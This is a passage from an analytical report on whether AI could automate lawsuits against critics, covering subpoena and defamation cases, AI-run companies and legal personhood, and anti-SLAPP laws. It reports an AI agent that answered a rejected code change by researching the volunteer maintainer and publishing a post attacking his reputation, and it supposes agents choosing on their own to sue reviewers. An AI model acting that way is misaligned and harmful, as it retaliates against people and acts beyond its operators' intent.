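In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to several nonprofit groups that had criticised it. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins, but the groups were not parties to the case.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It sought information about Musk, but Calvin said it also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for details of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including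 journalists and congressional offices. Both men denied that Musk funded their groups.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI wanted to know why Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's position and who was paying for it. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the company's conduct did not seem great.

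Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk and money. It is less convincing for the request for Calvin's messages about a state bill, which had little obvious connection to Musk's claims. OpenAI may have had a genuine interest in the lawsuit and also welcomed the pressure on its critics. The subpoenas were not SLAPPs as defined here, because OpenAI did not sue the recipients.

The subpoenas still burdened their recipients. A lawyer can ask for "all communications" on a subject in one sentence, but the recipient has to search years of messages and pay another lawyer to object. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover his group after the subpoena, which is a serious problem for a small organisation.

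There is no evidence that AI chose the recipients or wrote the demands. OpenAI had capable lawyers and could easily afford them. The episode suggests that a leading AI company was willing to use legal process in a way its critics found intimidating, but we can't infer from it whether the company would automate that process. Software could draft similar demands for a hundred groups, though a company can issue subpoenas only in a case already under way.

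### An executive sues a journalist

Maury Blackman's suit against the journalist Jack Poulson was more direct. Blackman was chief executive of Premise Data, a surveillance technology company, when Poulson published a police report of his arrest on suspicion of felony domestic violence on 14 September 2023. A confidential source had given Poulson the report. Blackman resigned that December. Gazetteer SF's *A former tech CEO is on a crusade to get the record* reports that he sued Poulson for $25 million in October 2024, arguing that he had lost his job because of the story. He brought more than a dozen claims, including defamation.

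Blackman's suit relied heavily on a California law against publishing arrest reports that a court has sealed. According to the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, the San Francisco City Attorney's office sent three letters before the suit demanding that Poulson and Substack, which hosts his newsletter, take down the reporting on Blackman. The office had threatened civil penalties under the same law, according to a legal brief reproduced by Reason (2026).

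Blackman also sued Poulson's nonprofit, Tech Inquiry, along with Substack and Amazon Web Services, which hosts Substack. Hosts can be attractive targets for someone who wants an article removed, because one article is worth very little to a company like Amazon. A host may find it cheaper to remove the article than to defend it, even if the author wants to fight.

The EFF, a digital rights group that represents Poulson, reports that the trial court threw out the whole complaint under California's anti-SLAPP law. Blackman appealed. On 30 September, Noble (2026) reported in *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO’s Meritless Lawsuit* that the California Court of Appeal had upheld the dismissal. The case had lasted almost two years, even though California has one of the oldest anti-SLAPP laws in the country.

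Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Blackman used AI, and he had little need of it. Someone who believes an article lost him a job as chief executive has a lot at stake, and under the earlier model such a plaintiff would probably sue whether or not AI made it cheaper. The case is good evidence that people in the technology industry will sue a critic for a very large sum, but it does little to show that AI would make them sue more often.

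AI could make more difference to how many people such a plaintiff threatens. The brief reproduced by Reason describes others who took an interest in the story. An official of the First Amendment Coalition had co-written an opinion piece about the attempts to remove it, and the law professor Eugene Volokh, who regularly links to his source material, wanted to write about it too. Both the coalition and Volokh had legally obtained the arrest report. Hiring a lawyer to pursue everyone who comments on a case or links to a document would be expensive, but software could find them and draft a letter to each for almost nothing.

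### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a change the agent submitted to the program's code, because the project required a human to take responsibility for contributions and had set that task aside for newcomers. The agent then looked into his past work and, in the post, accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It later posted an apology.

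The agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and said nobody had told it to write the attack. That account is hard to verify, and the operator had an obvious reason to minimise their part. If it is true, the agent responded to an ordinary refusal by trying to damage a person's reputation, although no human had a grievance against him.

The incident involved no lawsuit or legal threat, and Shambaugh was not a critic in the usual sense, since he had only turned down a piece of code. But the agent identified an opponent, collected material about him and wrote a hostile document, three steps that an automated lawsuit would also require. It could publish a blog post without anybody's approval, but a person would have had to approve the claim if it had tried to sue him through a service like JustClaim.

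An agent with a general instruction to protect a company's reputation might propose legal action against a reviewer, and a busy manager might approve it without much thought, along with a dozen other tasks. The risk in such a case comes from negligence, which the fourth premise as usually stated leaves out because it assumes a plaintiff who wants to silence somebody. There is no known example of such a case.

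### The bet on a lawsuit by an agent

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, people were betting on Polymarket, a prediction market, on whether one of its agents would sue a human by 28 February. According to *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?*, the price of a "Yes" share rose from 19 to 45 cents in less than a day. Each share would pay $1 if an agent sued by the deadline, so a price of 45 cents implied a probability of about 45%.

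The rules made this easier than it sounds. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28*, a page of data on the market, explains that a filing in any American court would count, even if the court later threw it out because an agent cannot be a plaintiff. A human could file it for the agent, as long as the papers named the agent as the plaintiff. Letters threatening to sue did not count.

Traders noticed that somebody could file a worthless suit just to win the bet. At 19 cents each, $1,000 would have bought about 5,260 shares, which would pay $5,260 if the answer was "Yes". The profit would be more than $4,000, before a court fee of a few hundred dollars at most, though a purchase of that size might have pushed up the price and reduced the profit.

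People traded $663,000 on the question. "Yes" shares last sold for 99.9 cents, which suggests that some filing satisfied the rules. But Struct doesn't identify a court, case number or defendant, so readers can't tell from the price who filed or why.

A popular Moltbook post seemed to describe an earlier case. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* describes an agent that announced it had "filed a lawsuit" against its owner over emotional distress and unpaid overtime, and complained that the owner had called its code verbose. The newspaper cites no court record. Fortune (2026) reported that there was no reliable way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a given post. A researcher at the security company Wiz had obtained login details that would have let him pose as any agent on the site.

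Even a genuine filing of this kind would reveal little about critics, because the agent in the post was complaining about its owner, not about anything the owner had published. If a bettor arranged the suit, it shows that people will file a pointless claim when they can profit from it, as nuisance suits had already shown.

### No documented campaign

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an automated campaign of lawsuits against critics. Kamal used AI in a dispute with a critic, but he brought one suit and AI did little of the work. OpenAI and Blackman put pressure on critics, but apparently without AI. The agent that attacked Shambaugh did not go to court. These cases clearly show that some people and companies are willing to use the law against critics. It is plausible, but still a guess, that they would also automate it.

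Some lawyers have probably already used AI to draft a suit over an article or a review. About a third of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara County show signs of AI use, and there is no obvious reason why complaints against critics would be an exception. Unless it contained a fabricated citation, such a complaint would look like any other.

A large campaign of lawsuits would be harder to miss than one of threatening letters, at least if it targeted journalists. Journalists write about being sued and can contact press freedom groups, and the plaintiff's name would appear on every complaint. The lack of any report is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has yet used AI to sue reporters in bulk. It is much weaker evidence about threatening letters. If a clinic used software to write to two hundred dissatisfied patients, and most of them deleted their reviews, each patient would have seen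 only one letter.

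## Whether an AI agent or an AI-run firm can sue

An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. It chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff, according to Quinn (2026), *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Suppose a customer posted a review accusing the shop of selling counterfeits. Luna could not sue the customer, because courts do not accept software as a plaintiff. The company behind the shop could sue, even if Luna had decided to do so and no human there had read the review.

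### Software is not a legal person, but a company is

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which includes being able to own property, make contracts, sue, and be sued. People and companies have it. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* says that AI agents do not have it in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. A judge would have an easy reason to dismiss a suit with an agent as the named plaintiff, like the one people bet on at Moltbook.

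Some American legislators want to make this explicit. Since 2022, they have introduced bills in twelve states that deny AI personhood, declare it non-conscious or include related provisions, and four have passed, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*. Idaho put its ban among the rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit, but the ban does not change the status of corporations and other business entities, according to the text reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*. Luna's company could therefore still sue in Idaho, though Luna itself could not, with or without the ban.

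The law also largely allows software to make a company's decisions. A corporation's directors usually have to be human, though they can follow a program's advice. A limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form, does not need directors. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic entities*, described a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can put an algorithm in control of a company without breaking the law.

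Delaware may go further by allowing a new kind of company that has an AI agent as its manager and can sue in its own name "at the agent's direction". Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the software firm Norm Ai, proposed this in July 2026 in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The company's single owner would have to keep it adequately funded or lose protection from its debts, and the company would have to log its activities. Both have an interest in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies and Norm Ai leads the partnership designing the framework.

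The bill was still a draft in mid-November, according to Quinn. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee has asked Delaware's governor for documents about it. Under the bill, the company would have to tell its counterparties that it was a test entity and how to complain. The draft, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), defines counterparties as those who enter into transactions with the company, so this protection would not obviously cover a critic who had never done business with it.

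### Companies need a lawyer

The main barrier for an AI-run company is that it cannot appear in US federal court without a lawyer. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), an association of California prisoners wanted to sue prison officers without paying the court fee. The US Supreme Court ruled that only human beings can have the fee waived, partly because of the long-standing rule that associations and companies can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. It added that artificial entities cannot take an oath or go to prison for perjury.

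A federal statute allows parties to conduct their own cases "personally or by counsel". The US District Court for the District of Idaho explained in one case that a corporation cannot do so personally. Its owner cannot represent it either, according to *Can I represent my own corporation?*, a page of advice for the public from the US District Court for the District of Arizona.

An AI-run firm can therefore sue today if it can get a lawyer to take the case. In every federal suit by a company, a human lawyer has to sign the filings and risks penalties for bad ones. But the rule doesn't limit how many suits a lawyer can sign, and one who is short of work might sign a lot of them.

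Most state courts have a similar rule, which they often relax for small claims. The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2004) told a man named Wessels that he could appear for his company in the state's small claims courts but not in federal court. Small claims courts are of limited use against critics, however, because they cap damages and, in some states, including Ohio and Texas, cannot hear libel claims.

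England is less strict about requiring companies to use lawyers. A company can start a claim without one, and an employee can speak for it at a small claims hearing, or at other trials if the judge allows it. Somebody senior in the company still has to sign a statement that the claim is true. The county courts, which hear small claims and where automation is easiest, usually cannot hear a libel case unless both sides agree, so libel claims go to the High Court. A plaintiff might still bring a dispute with a critic in the county courts as another kind of claim, such as breach of contract. A business that sues for libel also has to show that the statement caused it serious financial loss or is likely to.

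Rules against practising law without a licence are another obstacle. American states forbid unlicensed people to practise law for others, and drafting a document for somebody else's particular case often counts as practising law. In England, conducting litigation for another person without authorisation is a crime, which is why Garfield AI needed approval from the solicitors' regulator. These rules do not stop people from using software on their own cases, and they do little to restrain a company that has its AI draft a complaint and its lawyer check and sign it.

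### A company with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an LLC could continue to exist with no members (owners). *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes a founder who sets up a company, binds it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves. The program would still not be a legal person, but through the company it could in practice own property, make contracts and sue.

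Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, replies that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that a definition does not override a statute's detailed rules, and that New York's rules provide for periods without members. Virginia even lets a company start without any. Under a model law that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the founder's agreement can change. Even a dissolved company can bring lawsuits while it winds up its affairs.

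Scherer also thinks courts would find the result absurd. Bayern doubts they would have a good reason to intervene, especially if the company had already made millions of ordinary transactions before anyone objected. States generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that created it, so one permissive state would be enough. Bayern accepts that there will be no definite answers until such companies exist.

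According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez has said that AI probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because the state's procedures have too many "human touches". That does not settle the matter, since Bayern's company has a human founder.

Other objections are about what such companies might do. Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the idea, but leaves the dangers of such companies for another time. Some want humans to keep oversight of every legal entity, and he replies that a state could still regulate, sue or dissolve a memberless company. Shruti Rajagopalan raises a more practical difficulty in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law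 can find, question, prosecute and replace. A company without officeholders would leave the state no one to question, even though the state could dissolve it.

The company's lack of members would make little difference to a critic at the start of a case. The company would still need a lawyer in federal court, and it would behave much like a company whose only owner ignored it. The lack of members would matter later, if the critic won and wanted someone to pay.

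### When a manager approves the suit

Suppose a chain of clinics has an AI system that reads its online reviews, picks out those it classifies as defamatory and drafts a complaint against each reviewer. A manager approves the list and an outside lawyer signs the complaints. Legally, the company has decided to sue. A court can order the company to pay costs and can penalise the lawyer, but the manager personally risks little unless they lie under oath.

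A court asking why the clinics had sued would look first at the manager's purpose. This can matter a great deal, because the English statute in Setu Kamal's case required the judge to find that Kamal had intended some of the trouble he caused. But a manager who approved twenty suits in one morning could truthfully say that they had relied on the software and had not meant to silence anybody.

The system's records might contradict this. If somebody had told it to get rid of bad reviews as cheaply as possible, or if it ranked reviewers by how likely they were to give in, that would be much better evidence of purpose than courts usually get. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) similarly argue that a person who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, should be treated as having acted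 with actual malice. By the same reasoning, a manager who asked for the suits most likely to make reviewers give up would have intended that result.

However, a reviewer would normally get those records only in discovery, the expensive stage that critics most want to avoid. A reviewer who gets the suit dismissed early may never see them.

### When the AI instructs the lawyers

Suppose that Luna, or a system like it, emails a law firm and asks it to sue the customer. The software has decided to sue using authority the company gave it, perhaps in a general instruction to protect the shop's reputation. The lawyer who signs the complaint may be the only human who has thought about the case.

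Lawyers for a company take instructions from whoever the company has authorised. A careful lawyer would want proof that the software had this authority, and many would probably insist on speaking to a human. A lawyer might also worry about who would pay the bill. These practical checks depend on the lawyer.

If the case reached a deposition, the company would have to send a person to answer for it, and that person might know only what was in the agent's log. Cory Tomczyk made his most awkward admission under questioning, but an AI-run company might have nobody with anything comparable to admit. Li describes a reported incident in which an agent escalated a dispute with an insurer, which then reopened an investigation. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which argues against legal personhood for AI, recommends human control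 and readable decisions, among other things. Readable decisions would at least give the witness something to explain.

Ayres and Balkin offer two ways for the law to deal with software that has no intentions. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It can also hold the people and companies behind the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. They argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. In their account, the shop's company would be responsible for Luna's suit.

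They apply these ideas to defamation and copyright. The presumption works badly for lawsuits because every suit, even a well-founded one, foreseeably costs the defendant money. A court that presumed Luna intended this would have to treat all its suits as attempts to burden somebody. The objective standard is more useful because a judge could ask whether a reasonable plaintiff would have brought the claim, demanded as much money or filed as many motions. Kamal's £8 million valuation would probably have failed that test whether a barrister or a program had chosen it.

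*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. Judges could then adapt the answer to each area of law, but their rulings would be harder to predict, which is a disadvantage for a critic deciding whether to fight a claim or delete a post.

The company might not be the only one responsible. In 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. According to Li, the court held that both Workday and an employer using its software could be directly liable. A firm that sells a tool for choosing whom to sue might face a similar argument, but the Workday ruling came early in the case and concerned employment law.

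### When many people sue through one service

Sean West and Stephen Heitkamp, who founded the risk management company Hence Technologies, have predicted "litigation-as-a-service" platforms. According to Legal Dive, a customer with a complaint would click a few buttons to file a claim that would cost more to defend than to settle. A competitor could also use AI to search public information about a company and file hundreds of claims against it. West and Heitkamp compare this to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers overload a company's systems, except that suing is legal. They have a commercial reason to make the prospect sound alarming, but JustClaim already offers a modest version for debts.

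West and Heitkamp had companies in mind as the targets. If people used such a service against a critic, each user would decide to sue and sign their own complaint. *Rowland* would not block these suits, because individuals do not need a lawyer and those with little money can ask the court to waive the fee.

Courts could penalise the users, but many would have little money and might not have understood what they were signing. The service would not be a party. A regulator might accuse it of practising law without a licence, which would raise the question of whether a program that interviews people and writes their complaints gives legal advice or only helps them fill in a form. The answer varies by state and is often unclear.

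Courts would find the purpose of automated lawsuits especially hard to examine. Somebody who wanted to silence a reporter might pay for an automated litigation service and advertise it to people the reporter had annoyed. Each plaintiff could be sincere, and the organiser might never appear in court. A judge handling one of the complaints would see only an ordinary plaintiff with a weak case.

Libel law limits this, because a plaintiff generally has to show that the statement was about them. A politician's supporters cannot all sue over an article about the politician. The service would work better against a critic who had written about many identifiable people, such as a blogger who published a list of bad landlords.

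### Companies that cannot pay

Many protections for critics, including the English rule on costs and awards under American anti-SLAPP laws, rely on making the losing side pay. They work badly against a company with almost no assets. Suppose an English critic spends £50,000 winning a libel case and the court orders the company to pay £35,000 of it. The critic loses £15,000 if the company can pay, but £48,000 if it has only £2,000. In the cost model, this lowers *r*, the share of the defence bill that the critic recovers, from 0.7 to 0.04. The expected penalty *F* falls too, because the company cannot lose more than it has and limited liability normally protects its owners.

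Companies could litigate with almost no money in the bank long before AI. An AI-run company might do so more easily, since it has few wages to pay and so may need less money to operate.

The usual remedy is security for costs, which requires the plaintiff to pay money into court or provide a guarantee before the case can continue. An English judge can order a company to provide security if there is reason to believe it could not pay the defendant's costs, and if the order would be just. In the example, the company might have to provide £35,000 or have its claim stopped. Judges often set a lower sum or collect it in stages, and they try not to stifle a genuine claim just because the company is poor. The critic also has to pay a lawyer to apply for the order. Lack of money is not enough to justify an order against an individual, so the remedy would do little against individuals who use a litigation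 service.

Security for costs is less useful in the United States because the loser usually does not have to pay the winner's legal fees. Some states let a defendant demand a bond from an out-of-state plaintiff, which can be useful if another law makes the plaintiff liable for fees.

English courts can also order a person who controlled or funded a lawsuit to pay the costs. Such an order could be made against an owner who let an agent sue through a company with no assets. It would not help the defendant if the company had no members and had paid for the suit itself.

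Delaware's draft addresses the problem earlier by requiring proof of adequate capital before an AI-managed company can start. Whether that would help critics depends on how the state calculated the amount. A small shop with enough capital to pay its rent and suppliers might not be able to cover the legal bill of one customer it had sued.

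## Anti-SLAPP laws and their results

The Wausau paper waited almost 18 months for a judge to dismiss the suit against it. In San Francisco, the journalist Jack Poulson waited only about four months for a judge to throw out Maury Blackman's suit. *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over Journalist's Publication of Information About Sealed Arrest* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) dates that ruling to early February 2025. One reason for the difference is that California has an anti-SLAPP law and Wisconsin does not. Anti-SLAPP laws are the main safeguard that legislatures have written for critics, so the fifth premise, that present safeguards fail at high volume, depends heavily on what these laws cost to use and whom they leave out.

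### A motion under California's law

California's statute, printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), gives a defendant 60 days from receiving the complaint to file an anti-SLAPP motion, which asks the judge to strike claims over public speech. The court should hear the motion within 30 days unless it is too busy.

The defendant first has to show that the claim arises from speech the statute protects. Protected speech includes statements made in an official proceeding, such as a council meeting, and statements about an issue that an official body is considering. It also includes statements in a public forum on an issue of public interest, and other conduct that exercises free speech on a public issue. A report on a county meeting would easily qualify, but a review of one late delivery might not, because a judge could see it as a private quarrel.

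The plaintiff then has to establish "a probability" of winning. Under most anti-SLAPP laws, this means producing enough evidence to support a verdict if nobody contradicted it (Chance and Cuff, 2026, *Supreme Court Ruling Signals Trouble Ahead for Anti-SLAPP Statutes in Federal Court*). The judge reads sworn statements from both sides but does not decide whom to believe. With a sworn denial, Cory Tomczyk could have met this test on whether he used the slur, but he would still have lost without evidence of actual malice.

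Filing the motion pauses discovery until the judge rules, though the judge can allow specific requests for good cause. Under such a rule, Shereen Siewert probably would not have had to hand over her private messages. Either side can appeal the ruling immediately. A defendant who wins can recover legal fees from the plaintiff, while a plaintiff who wins can recover them only if the motion was frivolous or meant purely for delay. In the cost model, the pause lowers *d*, the cost of defending, and the fee award raises *r*, the share of that cost the target gets back.

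### What a successful motion costs

*Defendants' Motion for Attorney Fees* (2025) puts Poulson's fees and costs for the motion at $157,425.75. *Minutes of Hearing* (2025) records that in July 2025 the judge awarded his co-defendant Substack $211,102.50 in fees and $14,706.60 in costs. Each defendant's total is larger than the roughly $150,000 that the Wausau paper had spent by its first dismissal, after a much longer fight and without any anti-SLAPP law. San Francisco lawyers charge more than Wisconsin ones, and Blackman had brought more than a dozen claims, but the comparison still suggests that California's law helped these defendants mainly by making the plaintiff pay for their defence, and less by making that defence cheap.

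Fee awards also come late, so a critic without savings needs a lawyer who is willing to wait for payment. The judge ruled on fees almost six months after dismissing the suit, and the appeal that Noble describes lasted until September 2026.

Fee awards elsewhere are of a similar size. The New York Times recovered more than $171,000 under New York's law after a court dismissed the defamation claims against it in a case involving the actor Justin Baldoni, according to Greenspoon Marder's *The Baldoni Case Shows Why Anti-SLAPP Laws Matter*. These defendants were well funded and had expensive lawyers, so a small newspaper's motion might cost much less.

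Some cases continue after an anti-SLAPP motion. Valnet, a digital media company, sued the news site TheWrap over three articles from 2025 about its treatment of freelance writers and its owner's past in the pornography business. TheWrap (2026) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the company's central defamation claim in April 2026 and most of the others in July. A few claims remained, including one by Valnet's co-founder, and the two sides settled that November.

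A good anti-SLAPP law does not always prevent serious damage. A libel suit that lasted years nearly bankrupted the Center for Investigative Reporting in California, its general counsel told CJR.

### The model law and the remaining gaps

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, wrote the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act (UPEPA) to make anti-SLAPP laws stronger and more alike. Washington adopted it first, in May 2021, and Missouri became the seventeenth state to adopt it in July 2026, according to *Latest Developments*, a page kept by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

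The model law follows California's two steps but ties the second more closely to ordinary court procedure by having the judge apply the usual standards for dismissal and summary judgment. The defendant can in effect seek summary judgment before discovery instead of after it. The tie to ordinary procedure matters because Washington's supreme court struck down the state's earlier anti-SLAPP law in 2015 for letting judges decide disputed facts that the state constitution leaves to a jury.

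The model law goes further than California's by pausing the whole dispute between the two sides, not only discovery. It also lets the defendant seek a ruling and costs after the plaintiff voluntarily drops the claim. A plaintiff who sued many people, hoping to drop the case against anyone who resisted, would still face a bill for each defendant who had filed a motion.

In Montana, which adopted the model law in 2025, the political consultant Jake Eaton sued the news site Daily Montanan and the lawyer Gene Jarussi in May 2026. Jarussi had urged a legislative committee to investigate payments of about $1.8 million from the state's justice department to Eaton and his wife, and the site had reported on his complaint. *Judge tosses libel suit, awards attorneys’ fees to media outlet* (Tollefson, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in an order dated 6 October and awarded the defendants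 their fees. At the end of October, the court had not yet calculated the amount.

South Dakota became the 40th state with some kind of anti-SLAPP law in March 2026, according to News/Media Alliance's *Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model*. Some of these laws are weak, however. Virginia's gives critics immunity for certain statements but no special procedure for raising it early in a case, and it lets the judge decide whether to award legal fees. Texas narrowed its law in 2019 and exempted some trade-secret claims against employees. New laws also may not help people who have already been sued. Michigan's, for example, applies only to suits filed on or after 24 March 2026, according to RCFP's *Michigan*.

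### What judges do with the motions

New York University's database gives the best national picture of the results. First Amendment Watch's *Introducing The SLAPP Back Initiative* explains that the database's 500 cases from 2024 are those in which a court decided an anti-SLAPP motion on its merits. Judges dismissed 49% of the suits in whole or in part, according to CJR, including 46 of the 69 that involved the media. By subtraction, they dismissed about 46% of the other 431. News organisations may do better because they check their facts and hire specialist lawyers, or because their reporting is more clearly a matter of public interest than a customer's complaint.

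Madden and Granieri built the database from rulings that cite anti-SLAPP laws, so the 49% does not show what share of all SLAPPs these laws stop. The database omits critics who deleted an article before any ruling and those who never filed a motion. It includes any suit in which a defendant tried to use the law, even if the plaintiff had a sound claim, and a judge who denies a motion in such a case has applied the law correctly. A partial dismissal also counts as a success, although the critic may still have to fight the remaining claims, as TheWrap did.

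But a 49% rate is discouraging for a critic deciding whether to resist. People who receive a complaint rarely know how strong their case is, and may take the overall rate as their chance of getting the suit dismissed early. The studies found more criticism of companies after states passed these laws, which suggests that the laws encourage people to speak despite this uncertainty.

### The dispute over federal court

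A plaintiff can avoid much of this protection by suing in federal court. When a federal judge hears a state-law claim such as libel, state law determines what the plaintiff must prove, but federal rules determine the procedure. Anti-SLAPP laws seem to mix substance and procedure, because they protect speech mostly through deadlines, evidence requirements and a pause in discovery.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether to apply anti-SLAPP laws. RCFP lists five circuits that have refused to apply one or more of them: the Second, Fifth, Tenth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits. The First and Ninth still apply them. Chance and Cuff count four circuits that have yet to decide.

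The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reconsidered part of the question in *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (2025). The dispute began after San Diego turned the parking spaces outside a pizza shop into 15-minute zones. Ajay Thakore, who liked to park there, and his marketing agency, Gopher Media, sued the shop and its owner over alleged harassment and other wrongs. The shop countersued, alleging among other things that the agency had paid its employees to post more than a hundred negative reviews. Gopher Media filed an anti-SLAPP motion against the shop's claims, arguing that the reviews were protected speech. The trial judge denied the motion, and Gopher Media appealed.

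All eleven appeal judges agreed that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court has no automatic right to appeal before the case ends. They overruled the court's 2003 decision, which had allowed these appeals to spare defendants a trial over a meritless claim. The court reasoned that the motion turns on the same facts and legal questions as the rest of the case, so an early appeal would make judges consider them twice. The shop had also raised a fair concern that defendants could use the appeal to delay the case. But a critic who wrongly loses the motion must now either pay for the whole case or persuade a judge to make an exception.

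The court assumed, without deciding, that California's law still applies in federal court, and it did not change defendants' right to recover fees. Four judges wanted to hold that the law does not apply there at all. Two others thought it should, because the motion and the fee award together give defendants a substantive right. In *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*, Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025) described the ruling as preserving the law in federal cases "for now". Turner and Laidman had helped write a brief for Yelp and the First Amendment Coalition in the case.

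By then the Ninth Circuit had already removed most of what made the motion useful. It dropped the automatic pause in discovery in 2001, the 60-day deadline in 2016 and the "probability" test in 2018 (Ehrlich, 2026, *How Berk v. Choy validates 25 years of Ninth Circuit dissents*). Federal judges there now treat an anti-SLAPP motion much like a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment. If the motion challenges the plaintiff's evidence, the plaintiff gets discovery first. The defendant's main remaining advantage is the fee award.

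Federal courts may also stop requiring plaintiffs to show evidence of a probable win. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Berk v. Choy* that a patient suing a doctor in federal court need not attach an expert's sworn statement to the complaint, although Delaware law requires one. The federal rules already specify what a complaint must contain, so the state could not add to it. Ehrlich argues that the same reasoning rules out the probable-win requirement, and Bloomberg Law's *California Anti-SLAPP Law Takes a Hit in Supreme Court Ruling* (2026) says the decision casts "significant doubt" on the California law's future in federal court. But the judge in TheWrap's case still granted both of its motions after *Berk*.

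*New York's Anti-SLAPP Act* (Lewis and White, 2026) reports that defamation plaintiffs in New York who can choose federal court now do so, though most libel suits do not qualify.

### Europe's directive

The European Union adopted Directive 2024/1069 in April 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to write it into national law. It requires them to let courts quickly dismiss manifestly unfounded claims against public participation, and to make those who bring abusive claims pay the costs. A claim with some merit can therefore survive early dismissal even if the plaintiff's main aim is to wear the critic down.

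The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, only about 111 of the 1,303 suits (8.5%) that CASE recorded from 2010 to 2024 meet that condition. Courts may find that somewhat more qualify, because the directive counts a case as cross-border unless both parties live in the country where the court sits and everything else relevant to the dispute is there too. A critic sued over an article about foreign bank accounts could argue that the case qualifies. But a local clinic's suit against local patients would almost certainly fall outside the directive.

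Member states can extend the protection to domestic cases. Germany's draft law did not, although a German advice centre for people facing SLAPPs found a cross-border element in only 11 of its roughly 40 cases. In December 2025, press freedom groups tracking progress expected most member states to miss the deadline.

### Britain's limit to economic crime

The British provisions that Dan Neidle used against Setu Kamal are sections 194 and 195 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Section 194 provides for court rules that let a judge strike out a SLAPP before trial unless the claimant shows that the claim is more likely than not to succeed, which is a harder test for claimants than California's. But section 195 defines a SLAPP narrowly. As CMS's *High court dismisses libel claim and delivers first ruling under new SLAPP* explains, the defendant's speech must concern economic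 crime, such as fraud or tax evasion, and have some purpose connected with fighting it. The claimant must also have restrained that speech, or meant to, and have had the kind of intention the judge found in Kamal's case.

In the example of the property company with twenty critics, someone who accused the company of evading tax might have protection, but a tenant who complained that its flats were damp would have none, however abusively the company behaved.

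Even Neidle, a lawyer writing about tax, had to produce a lot of evidence. The UK Anti-SLAPP Coalition's *The first ‘statutory SLAPP’ only underscores the need for universal anti-SLAPP protections* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the judgment's 73 pages deal with whether the claim met the definition of a SLAPP. The coalition adds that Kamal offered no sworn evidence, so the judge could infer his intentions from his conduct. A claimant with a good legal team would probably contest every point.

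The judge suggested that a claimant's conduct in some future case might show something like "reckless or wilful disregard for, or blindness to" the requirements of proper litigation, and left open how the law should treat such conduct. This may matter for automated suits, because a manager who approved twenty claims without reading them might fit that description, even if they never meant to silence anyone.

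### Ontario's balancing test

Ontario's law, passed in 2015, allows a judge to dismiss a suit even if it might succeed. The defendant must first show that the speech relates to a matter of public interest. The plaintiff must then show grounds to believe that the claim has substantial merit and that the defendant has no valid defence. The plaintiff must also show that the harm from the speech is serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting it.

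The last step addresses a problem that California's law does not. Suppose a blogger makes a small mistake about a rich developer, who loses nothing by it. Under California's test, the developer's claim could go ahead if the evidence supported it, but an Ontario judge could dismiss it because the harm was trivial. AI should be good at searching a critic's work for small mistakes, so the power to dismiss such claims could become more useful.

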